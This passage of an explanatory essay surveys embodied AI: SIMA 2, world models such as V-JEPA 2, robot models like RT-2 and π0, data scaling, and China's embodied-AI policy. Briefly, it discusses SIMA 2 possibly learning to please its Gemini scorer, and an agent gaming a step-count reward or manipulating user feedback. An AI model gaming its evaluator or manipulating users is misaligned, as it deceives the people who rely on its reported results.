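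SIMA 2 sees the same screen as a human player and gets no hidden information from the game. It writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing, with descriptions of what they were doing. A larger Gemini model added examples of reasoning and conversation, and the team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve SIMA 2's ability to converse. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Training covered seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*, and three research environments.

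In these familiar games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each of two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

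People new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample from *ASKA*. SIMA 2 was approaching this level, but the time limits were tight and people tended to fail by running out of time. After two or three tasks, people had usually worked out the controls and the layout of the world, so the team had to measure their first attempts. SIMA 2 needed a separate training process to improve.

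That process let the agent practise without human examples:

1. A Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task, such as gathering berries.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

On a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. Gemini did the scoring, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. However, the team also took an agent that had practised in this way and directed it through the game by hand. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour, which is hard to explain if it had only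 learned to get high scores from Gemini.

The team then moved the practice into worlds generated by a model rather than built by programmers. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. Genie 3, a world model that DeepMind announced in August 2025, starts from a description of a place, such as a street or a forest. As the player presses keys, it generates video of what they would see next, at 24 frames per second. The scenes stay consistent for a few minutes.

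SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could find its way to named objects in Genie 3's photorealistic scenes. After practising in generated cities, it also improved on most of the tasks in generated natural landscapes. These results suggest that agents could have an unlimited supply of places to practise. They are weaker evidence than the result from *ASKA*, because one learned model generated the world and another judged success, so nothing in the setup would correct errors in Genie 3's physics.

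### How much of the ability came from Gemini

Gemini's training on text, images and video had not taught it to control a character in these games. Without further training, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the team had put considerable effort into the instructions.

The most plausible explanation for SIMA 2's breadth is that gameplay taught it to use the controls and Gemini supplied most of its understanding of what to do with them. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It could also draw on what people have written about *Minecraft*. SIMA 1, which also learned from gameplay but learned language from scratch, could barely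 do anything in that game. The two agents differ in other ways, including SIMA 2's reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much Gemini contributed.

Did learning to act make Gemini more intelligent in return? The team tested this by comparing SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model without the game training. The changes are relative to that model's score:

| Test | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning as well |
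|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team presents this result as good news, because training on movements can destroy a language model's other abilities and SIMA 2 kept most of them. That's fair if the aim is a useful game-playing agent. But the result counts against the claim that acting produces general intelligence, because the comparison is close to the two-copies experiment and the copy that acted in 3D worlds did worse on all three tests.

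Training a network on any narrow skill tends to damage its other skills, and in this experiment that damage could hide a real benefit from acting. A fairer comparison would give the other copy an equal amount of training on something equally unrelated to mathematics. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a simulated body improves abstract reasoning.

The SIMA Team hopes that these skills will eventually transfer to robots. Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, was open-minded about this but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

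### The case for learning from experience

Some of the researchers behind this kind of work had a theoretical reason to expect much more from it. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of obtaining reward. Their example is a squirrel that, to avoid hunger, must recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its food and keep other squirrels from stealing it. The squirrel does not need separate goals for perception, movement, memory and social skills, because eating requires all of these abilities. A machine pursuing a simple reward in a rich enough environment might likewise develop every ability we associate with intelligence.

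Even if this describes squirrels correctly, it may not be a good way to build AGI. The paper doesn't guarantee how long the learning would take. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet, and XLand's agents spent their 850 years on coloured blocks. Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised a different objection in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). A reward is a single number, but people want several things at once, such as a car that is both fast and safe. Designers can add the goals together, but they have to decide in advance how much danger to accept for more speed, and a system that is given only the total can't easily revise that trade-off later.

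In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up most of the best human-written data, or soon will. They add that a system that imitates people has trouble discovering what people don't know. Learning from experience avoids both limits, they argue, because an agent generates better data as it gets better at acting. They therefore expect learning from experience to overtake learning from human data.

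In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton call for agents that learn over months or years, not just within one short conversation, and whose rewards come from what actually happens. For example, a cake's rating should come from someone who has eaten it, because someone who has only read the recipe is guessing. A fitness assistant could likewise learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Their main example of success is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

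AlphaProof had no physical or simulated body and got all the feedback it needed from a program that checks proofs. So the argument supports acting and learning from the consequences, as Ma and Narayanan's does, but it doesn't support a special role for the body.

The examples also suggest some limits to learning from experience. A beginner that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, which is largely why AlphaProof began with human proofs, SIMA 2 with Gemini, and the Playroom agent with imitation. Human data may be the easiest way past that stage, even if experience matters more later. Feedback can also be slow and ambiguous. A proof checker gives a definite answer within moments, but the fitness assistant may not learn for months whether its user is healthier, and even then the cause might be a less stressful job. I would be surprised if experience were equally useful in both cases.

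An agent may also raise its reward in ways its designers did not intend. A fitness assistant rewarded for recorded steps could persuade its user to strap the tracker to a dog. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied in a 2025 essay that this does not solve the problem, because a capable agent could also learn to manipulate the feedback.

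### Learning mostly by watching

Yann LeCun thinks reinforcement learning should play a much smaller part. In a 2016 talk, he compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry. A reward gives a system one number occasionally, whereas every second of video gives it a great deal to predict. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed an AI system centred on a world model. The system would learn the model largely by observation, then use it to predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that minimises a cost function.

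The difficulty is deciding what to predict. A model that must predict every pixel of a windy field uses much of its capacity on the position of each blade of grass, which is unpredictable and rarely matters. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the scene instead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

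Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from Meta that LeCun co-wrote, applied the idea to more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hides parts of a clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses these to guess the lists for the hidden parts. Training minimises

‖ *P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*) ‖<sub>1</sub>

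Here *x* is the clip with parts missing, *y* is the complete clip, *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and Δ is an input to the predictor that marks which parts are missing. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.7), the penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every clip the same list, but the predictions would then be useless. To prevent this, the targets come from *E*′, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow running average of the encoder's weights. Training never adjusts *E*′ directly to reduce the penalty.

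V-JEPA 2 was good at anticipating what people do. Given a kitchen video that stopped one second before the next action, a small network trained on V-JEPA 2's output included the right action among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the previous best system. Connected to a language model, V-JEPA 2 also set records for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. These tests show that watching helps a system understand video, but they don't measure whether it helps with questions unrelated to video, where Lin and colleagues' much smaller networks gained nothing.

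### Planning a robot's movements

Video alone doesn't show which command makes a robot's arm move left. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a physical robot arm that a person was steering remotely. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether it succeeded. The new predictor learned to predict the summary of the next scene from the current scene and a movement. The whole system was trained on more than 16,000 hours of other video for every hour of robot data.

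To pick up a cup, the robot works like this:

1. Someone supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding the cup, and the encoder turns it into a summary *z*<sub>goal</sub>.
2. The encoder does the same for the robot's current view.
3. The planning program samples 800 possible movements and uses the predictor to estimate the scene that each would produce.
4. It measures how far each predicted scene is from the goal, as ‖*z*<sub>predicted</sub> − *z*<sub>goal</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>, and samples new movements close to the best ones. It repeats this ten times.
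5. The robot makes the chosen movement, which can be at most about 13 centimetres, and then looks again and plans the next one.

Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs movements directly and had learned from over a million robot recordings:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
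|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp. The placing task included extra photographs, which may explain the difference, and ten trials give only a rough estimate.

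For the placing tasks, people supplied photographs of the robot holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. People had therefore already divided the task into steps, and the model planned only one movement ahead at a time. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Nvidia's Cosmos, a world model that generates video, needed four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many samples, and failed every placing trial.

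This is good evidence that a machine can learn much of what it needs for simple object handling by watching, and then learn to act from a small amount of robot data. It fits the later kitten experiments, in which watching could teach some of what walking teaches. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the robot can only move objects towards a picture that someone has chosen for it. A learned world model also isn't the only way to plan movements. Language models have since controlled robots by writing programs that don't use one.

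### What counts as a world model

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris to pursue this approach. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in San Francisco. Its first product, Marble, generates 3D scenes from text and pictures. Both companies work on "world models", a term Li calls one of the "most overloaded" in AI, and the two founders define it somewhat differently. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Li's description covers how objects respond to force, and also how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured.

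A system could show a garden convincingly from every side without being able to predict what happens when someone kicks over a flowerpot. V-JEPA 2 can help a robot move a cup, but its predictions are lists of numbers that people can't view as a scene. Success at displaying a world is therefore poor evidence of progress at predicting what happens in it, and vice versa, even if both companies use the same name for what they are building.

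In a 2025 essay, *LLMs and World Models*, Melanie Mitchell raised a similar doubt about language models and pointed out that researchers have no agreed definition of "world model". For example, they disagree about whether the Othello network's large collection of separate rules counts as a model of the board. Whichever definition they use, they can test how useful the rules are by giving the network positions in which the rules fail.

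## Robot models trained on human demonstrations

V-JEPA 2 controls a robot arm by predicting the result of each possible movement. Most leading robot models learn to copy people without making such predictions. A person steers a robot remotely through a task (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. DeepMind's Playroom agent began in much the same way, but these robots are physical, and the network usually starts as a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures. Training it on robot recordings turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

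A vision-language-action model (VLA) trains on web data and then on robot recordings, so researchers can test whether either kind of training helps with the other. If acting through a body produces general intelligence, training on the robot recordings should make the model better at reasoning.

### Writing movements as text

Google DeepMind built the first vision-language-action model (VLA), RT-2 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). The team took two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and trained them further on robot demonstrations, 130,000 by Williams's count. People had recorded these on 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

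A vision-language model can only output tokens, so the team wrote the movements as tokens too. At each step, RT-2 outputs eight whole numbers. The first is a signal for ending the task. Three more give the distance the gripper should move along each axis, another three its rotation, and the last how far it should open. For everything except the ending signal, a program divides the possible range into 256 equal bins and uses the number of the bin as the token:

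bin = ⌊256 × (*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>) / (*d*<sub>max</sub> − *d*<sub>min</sub>)⌋

Here *d* is the displacement, and the brackets mean rounding down. Brohan and colleagues don't give the range in centimetres, so suppose that it runs from −10 to 10. If the person moved the gripper 3.2 cm to the right:

1. The displacement is 13.2 cm above the bottom of a 20 cm range.
2. 256 × 13.2 / 20 = 168.96, which rounds down to 168.
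3. The training example therefore contains the token "168", and training makes that token more probable whenever the camera shows a similar scene with a similar instruction.
4. When RT-2 later outputs "168", the robot's software converts it to the middle of that bin, about 3.16 cm.

Rounding changes a movement by at most 0.4 millimetres, which hardly matters for picking up a can. When asked to bring a drink, one version of RT-2 wrote a short plan to pick up the 7up can, followed by "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". With the assumed range, the 143 is a movement of about 12 millimetres, and numbers close to 128 mean almost no movement. The robot makes this small movement and takes a new picture, and the model then generates the next eight numbers. The largest version could repeat this cycle only one to three times a second.

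### What the web taught RT-2

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller model that learned from the same robot recordings but had not started as a vision-language model. Both succeeded on just over 90% of instructions from the training data. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 succeeded 32% of the time and RT-2 62%. The gap was larger for instructions that depended on knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. On those, RT-1 succeeded 17% of the time and the best version of RT-2 60%.

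They also varied the training while keeping the network's design the same:

| Number of weights | Training | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Robot data only | 9% |
| 5 billion | Web data, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web data, then both together | 44% |
| 55 billion | Web data, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web data, then both together | 62% |

Comparing the first two rows exaggerates the benefit of web data, because a network with 5 billion weights is far too large to learn well from robot recordings alone. RT-1, with 35 million weights, did much better on the same recordings. But RT-2 still beat RT-1 by 30 points, so general pretraining clearly helped. The last two rows suggest that training on web data also has to continue during robot training, probably because the network otherwise forgets some of what it learned earlier.

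Pretraining did not teach RT-2 any new movements. It could work out that a rock would make a good improvised hammer, and could pick the rock up because the recordings included picking things up. It was poor at wiping with a towel, folding one or grasping an object by its handle, because it had learned little about these from the recordings. When a related model trained to push blocks around a table pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the edge. Brohan and colleagues had expected these limits, and thought that more varied recordings, or videos of people, might supply the missing skills.

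### Continuous movement

Writing movements as tokens has drawbacks. The −log *p* penalty treats tokens as unrelated labels. If the right answer is 168, putting too much probability on 169 is penalized as much as putting it on 20, although the first mistake is harmless and the second could knock over a glass. Producing tokens one at a time is also slow.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by researchers from Google, Stanford and Berkeley among others, introduced a different method with its model π0 that October. π0 joins a vision-language model of about 3 billion weights to a smaller network that outputs the movements as ordinary decimal numbers, 50 steps at a time. The smaller network learns by a method called flow matching. The training program takes a recorded movement *A* and some random noise *ε*, and blends them:

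*x*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

where τ is between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees the blend and the camera images, which together make up its input, and training minimises

‖ *v*(*x*<sub>τ</sub>, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*) ‖²

where *o* is what the robot observes and *v* is the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot starts with fresh noise and follows the network's directions in ten small steps. For a single number, suppose the noise is −0.8 cm and the right movement is 3.2 cm. The network should output 4.0, and ten steps of 0.4 lead from one to the other.

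Flow matching also helps when there is more than one good way to do something. If some people reached around a cup on the left and others on the right, a network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different complete paths, each of which avoids the cup. π0 could produce up to 50 movements a second, which was fast enough to fold laundry.

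Its successor π0.5, from April 2025, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of its training showed a mobile robot doing household tasks. The rest consisted of data from other robots, data from the web and examples of dividing a job into steps. Without the web data, the model was worse at finding unfamiliar objects, much as one would expect from the RT-2 results. In late 2025 the company added practice by trial and error, which more than doubled how many times per hour robots could complete the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

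More recently, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded clothes with a pair of large industrial arms. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model had been trained on folding only with much smaller, hobby-grade arms. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks, so it had to combine folding learned on the small arms with control of the large ones. This shows transfer between bodies, but only between physical tasks.

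The models still need preparation for most jobs. Physical Intelligence says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that adapting π0 and π0.5 takes computing power and complicated data processing. It now sells this as a service, in which customers upload recordings of their own robots and get back a model trained for their application. A person starting the same job would also need some training, but could usually learn without a separate computing process like this one, and would remember the last job.

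### Gemini Robotics and the car factory

Google DeepMind followed RT-2 with Gemini Robotics, a family of models based on its Gemini language models. Version 1.5, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that September, writes out some reasoning before it moves. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that version 2 added control of a humanoid's whole body, including walking and crouching. It comes with a separate reasoning model that plans the steps of a longer job and checks whether each one worked. A smaller version can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Parada calls the release a milestone on the path to "AGI in the physical world", a goal close to the standard of physical AGI. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, in DeepMind's own results,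 robots using version 2 were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, after testing it in its laboratories on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the improvement in success rates as 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. These are relative increases, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

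The results for single tasks are more informative. The robotics article 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a mug off its hook and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

This is fast progress, but a household robot that fails to sweep up the crumbs every other time would not save anyone much work.

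The highest success rate, 96%, comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them. DeepMind has not disclosed how many trials there were, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counted as one success. If 96% is the chance of placing one bracket correctly and a container needs 20, the robot would fill only 44% of containers without a mistake (0.96<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.44). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the robot's performance, which dropped only slightly on the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

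The reliability a robot needs depends on the job. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in a podcast interview, A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), that a warehouse can tolerate several failed grasps in a hundred, because someone picks up the dropped boxes at the end of the day. Dropping a silicon wafer could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a robot that brings an old person hot soup must never tip the tray. A broad survey, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), found no evidence that any robot had worked unattended for a sustained period across a broad range of tasks, so these robots are still far from meeting the standard of physical AGI.

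### Does robot training improve reasoning?

RT-2 is good evidence that general pretraining improves robots. Brohan and colleagues did not test whether the robot recordings also improved the model's general reasoning. Danny Driess and colleagues at Google had come closer to testing this in *PaLM-E*, published a few months earlier.

PaLM-E feeds images and robot measurements into a language model as though they were words, and the model writes a plan in text that other software carries out step by step. Driess and colleagues trained it on a mixture of web data and data from several real and simulated robots. In one simulated planning task with only a few hundred examples, training on the whole mixture roughly doubled the model's success rate compared with training on that robot's data alone. Less than a tenth of the mixture involved robots, so the general data probably accounted for much of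 the improvement, though data from the other robots may have helped too.

Driess and colleagues also measured how much language ability survived the training. The version with 12 billion weights lost 87% of its original performance on tests that require writing text, while the largest version, with 562 billion, lost only 4%. A large network can apparently learn from robot data with little damage to its language ability. But if acting or planning for a body had made the model a much better thinker, the largest version should have improved on these tests instead of getting slightly worse.

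Researchers have since found the same damage in VLAs. In *ChatVLA* (2025), Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues asked existing robot models ordinary questions about images. OpenVLA, a popular model that had been trained to output movements, scored zero. A modest amount of training on images and text restored much of the ability, so the network had evidently kept much of its knowledge but stopped using it to answer questions. In *Actions as Language* (2025), Asher Hancock and colleagues avoided most of the loss by describing movements in plain English and training only a small set of added weights. In recent models, Physical Intelligence similarly prevents the part that generates continuous movement from altering the vision-language model.

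All these methods are meant to limit the harm that robot training can do to a model's general ability. Forgetting could be hiding a small benefit from the robot data, as it could with SIMA 2's lower scores. But RT-2's advantage over RT-1 was visible in an ordinary robot test, so if robot data improved reasoning as much as web data improves robots' ability to recognise objects, someone should have noticed by now.

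The benefit of general ability to a robot is also limited. *VLM4VLA*, a January 2026 study by Jianke Zhang and colleagues, turned a range of vision-language models into robot models in the same way and tested them in simulators. Starting from a vision-language model was consistently better than starting from nothing. But the models that scored best on general tests did not reliably become the best robot controllers, nor did extra training in skills such as answering questions about a robot's surroundings reliably help. The main weakness was in how the networks processed images for control. RT-2 had shown a similar limit, as it gained no new movements from the web.

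So far, general ability has mostly transferred from models pretrained without a body to robots. This is a difficulty for the claim that bodies are the fastest route to general intelligence. The pattern might change if robots ever collected enough data to rival the web.

### The data gap

Goldberg says progress is slow because robots have very little data to learn from. Nobody has a collection of robot movements comparable to the photographs and text used to train vision and language models. The problem is also harder, because a robot model has to turn a stream of images into commands for many joints, while a language model only has to choose the next token. Robots have learned to fly, walk and do backflips in simulation, but Goldberg says simulation has been much less useful for handling objects, because even the forces involved in rolling a pen between the fingers are hard to simulate.

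To show the size of the gap, Goldberg compares the two kinds of data in hours, an idea that came from a researcher at Physical Intelligence:

- The company had collected 10,000 hours of teleoperation, which is roughly one year of continuous work.
- At about two hours per book, a person would need 1.2 billion hours to read the text that trains a large vision-language model.
- 1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000, so at one year per 10,000 hours, the robot would need about 120,000 years to catch up.

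The last figure assumes a single robot that never stops. With 10,000 robots working around the clock, the job would take 12 years. At $25 an hour for the operator and equipment, collecting all the data would cost $30 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The gap reflects how few robots people are paying to operate as much as how hard robotics is.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether a network learns as much from an hour of folding towels as from an hour of reading. LeCun's comparison of bytes had the same weakness. A robot model also doesn't have to learn everything from robots, because it starts as a vision-language model already trained on images and text. RT-2 needed a tiny fraction of Goldberg's total to put a can beside the right photograph. But its failures with towels suggest that it needed far more varied data, which 10,000 robots all folding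 the same towel wouldn't provide.

### More robots, pooled data and people with cameras

The most direct way to collect more data is to expand teleoperation. Companies employ people in shifts to steer robots, and in China they often have government support. Others use cheaper equipment, such as handheld grippers that record a person's movements without a robot. Generalist AI, an American start-up, reported in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That total is 27 times as much as in Goldberg's example, but at that weekly rate, reaching 1.2 billion hours would still take about 2,300 years.

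Laboratories can also pool their recordings. For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), researchers at 21 institutions combined more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the combined set succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. This suggests that tasks such as lifting a cup are similar enough across robot arms for recordings from one arm to help train another, even when their joints and cameras differ.

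The largest potential source of demonstrations is people, who spend most of the day handling things. A worker or volunteer wears a camera on glasses or a headband, and software estimates the positions of the wrists and fingers in each frame. The training program then treats the hands as another kind of robot. In *EgoMimic* (2024), Simar Kareer and colleagues used Meta's Aria glasses and found that adding an hour of these recordings helped a robot more than adding another hour of teleoperation, partly because people work much faster with their own hands.

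Kareer and a team at Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that the benefit of human recordings depends on the model's earlier training. Their recordings showed people sorting eggs or tidying a dresser in ways that no robot had demonstrated. A model trained on little robot data learned almost nothing from them, but one trained on many robots, tasks and places performed nearly twice as well with the recordings as without. Varied training seems to lead the network to represent a human hand and a robot gripper similarly, even though it is never given an explicit match between the two.

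The clearest measurement of how skill grows with hours comes from *EgoScale*, a February 2026 study from Nvidia. It trained robot models on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video and measured how well they predicted the movements of hands in videos they had not seen. The error followed a simple rule:

error ≈ *a* − *b* ln(hours)

where *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of the data therefore reduced the error by the same amount, whether from 1,000 hours to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The error also predicted how well a real robot would perform. After a short second stage, in which people and robots recorded the same tasks, the best model controlled a hand with 22 joints and succeeded 54% more often on average than a model without the video training.

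Nvidia's rule is encouraging for robotics because a company can estimate how much more video would help before paying for it. It also means that each improvement takes twice as much video as the last. Going from 20,854 hours to Goldberg's 1.2 billion would take about 16 doublings, and the rule must stop holding at some point because error can't fall below zero. Nvidia tested hand movements and robot tasks, so its rule doesn't show that the same video would improve reasoning.

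### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks had built Cog to learn through its body, but in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy" to think that humanoids would soon become dexterous by watching videos of people. The videos don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip before an object slips.

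Brooks describes an experiment from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson. A person picks up a match and lights it in about seven seconds. After an injection numbs the fingertips, the person takes almost four times as long and fumbles repeatedly, though the eyes and muscles work as well as before. A video of the first attempt would not contain the touch signals that made it easy.

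Brooks's second argument draws on machine learning's success with speech, images and text. Engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and encode each of these signals before large networks arrived. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned which parts of speech people need to hear. Touch has no comparable tradition, so Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and don't yet know how to collect the right data.

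One reply is that robots keep doing things that seem to need touch. Gemini Robotics 2 tied knots and sealed a plastic bag, and version 2.5 also tied bows. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence trained its robots on chores chosen to be difficult, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and they succeeded about half the time with simple two-fingered grippers. People can also manage without touch. The person in Johansson's experiment eventually lit the match, and for two decades surgeons performed delicate operations through robots that gave them almost no sense of touch, learning to judge from the image how hard they were pulling on a stitch.

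These examples count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that vision can't teach dexterity at all. They are weaker evidence against the claim that robots without touch will remain slow and unreliable. A robot that succeeds half the time at washing a pan does roughly as well as one would expect of a person with numb fingers. Vision also fails with some ordinary objects. Goldberg's example is the transparent wrapper from a packet of crackers, which depth sensors often miss completely but a person would recognise without thinking by how it feels and crumples.

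The other reply is to record touch. Several groups have built gloves that measure pressure while the wearer works. In October 2025 Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticised, announced a humanoid whose fingertips can detect a force of about three grams. If Brooks is right, models trained with touch data should soon outperform models trained only on video, especially at tasks such as lighting a match. If both perform equally well after the same number of hours of demonstrations, that would suggest touch matters less to machines than it does to people.

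## China's programme to reach general intelligence through robots

China's government has started paying for robot data on a national scale. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that the government's programme has two goals beyond better robots: to make China richer by using AI throughout the economy, and to reach AGI. Their report comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that writes mainly for American policymakers.

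"Embodied AI" in this programme covers humanoid robots, drones, self-driving cars and agents in simulations. CSET also includes a planned "social simulator" in Wuhan, so a Chinese success in embodied AI might not involve a physical body.

### What the policies say

These are some of the main documents that Hannas and colleagues describe:

| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing city | Names embodied AI among new paths to explore in developing general AI |
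| November 2023 | Industry ministry | Calls for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models |
| October 2024 | National Library of Standards | Grades embodied AI in stages, the last of which is AGI |
| February 2025 | Beijing city | Plans for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
| March 2025 | Premier's annual work report | Includes embodied AI for the first time |
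| April 2025 | Shanghai city | Puts computing infrastructure for training robots first among its general AI tasks |
| August 2025 | Shanghai city | Sets out a plan for the local industry up to 2028 |
| October 2025 | Communist Party's Central Committee | Selects embodied AI for faster development |

In CSET's descriptions, only the documents from May 2023, October 2024 and April 2025 connect robots with general AI. The two city documents use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". According to a translator's note to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese writers usually use it to mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human thought. That is fairly close to AGI if AGI means a machine with a wide range of abilities, but an official could also use the term for a good chatbot.

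### What the researchers say

Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who founded the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, expects embodied AGI to be the next step after language models. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to AGI: models built from large amounts of data, embodied models and imitation of the brain. The neuroscientist Pu Muming thinks language models and embodiment are compatible, because a language model could serve as a robot's brain.

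Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that people commonly see embodied AI as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. These claims are very different, because if a body is part of the definition, robots are necessary for AGI whether or not they help a machine think.

CSET also argues that a group of robots might learn much faster than a single robot, because each can sample different experiences and share what it learns with the others over a network. This is a good argument for the route claim, provided the experiences really are different.

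### Zhu Songchun's crow

Zhu Songchun has the most developed alternative to language models. He worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020 to set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to CSET, the institute has chosen not to pursue very large language models.

Zhu compares AGI to a crow and language models to parrots, which can repeat what people say without understanding it. In a 2017 essay, he described crows that drop nuts on a road for cars to crack. They learn to do this at a pedestrian crossing, where they can collect the pieces safely once the traffic stops. A hungry crow works this out from a few observations of cars and traffic lights, without being trained on millions of labelled examples.

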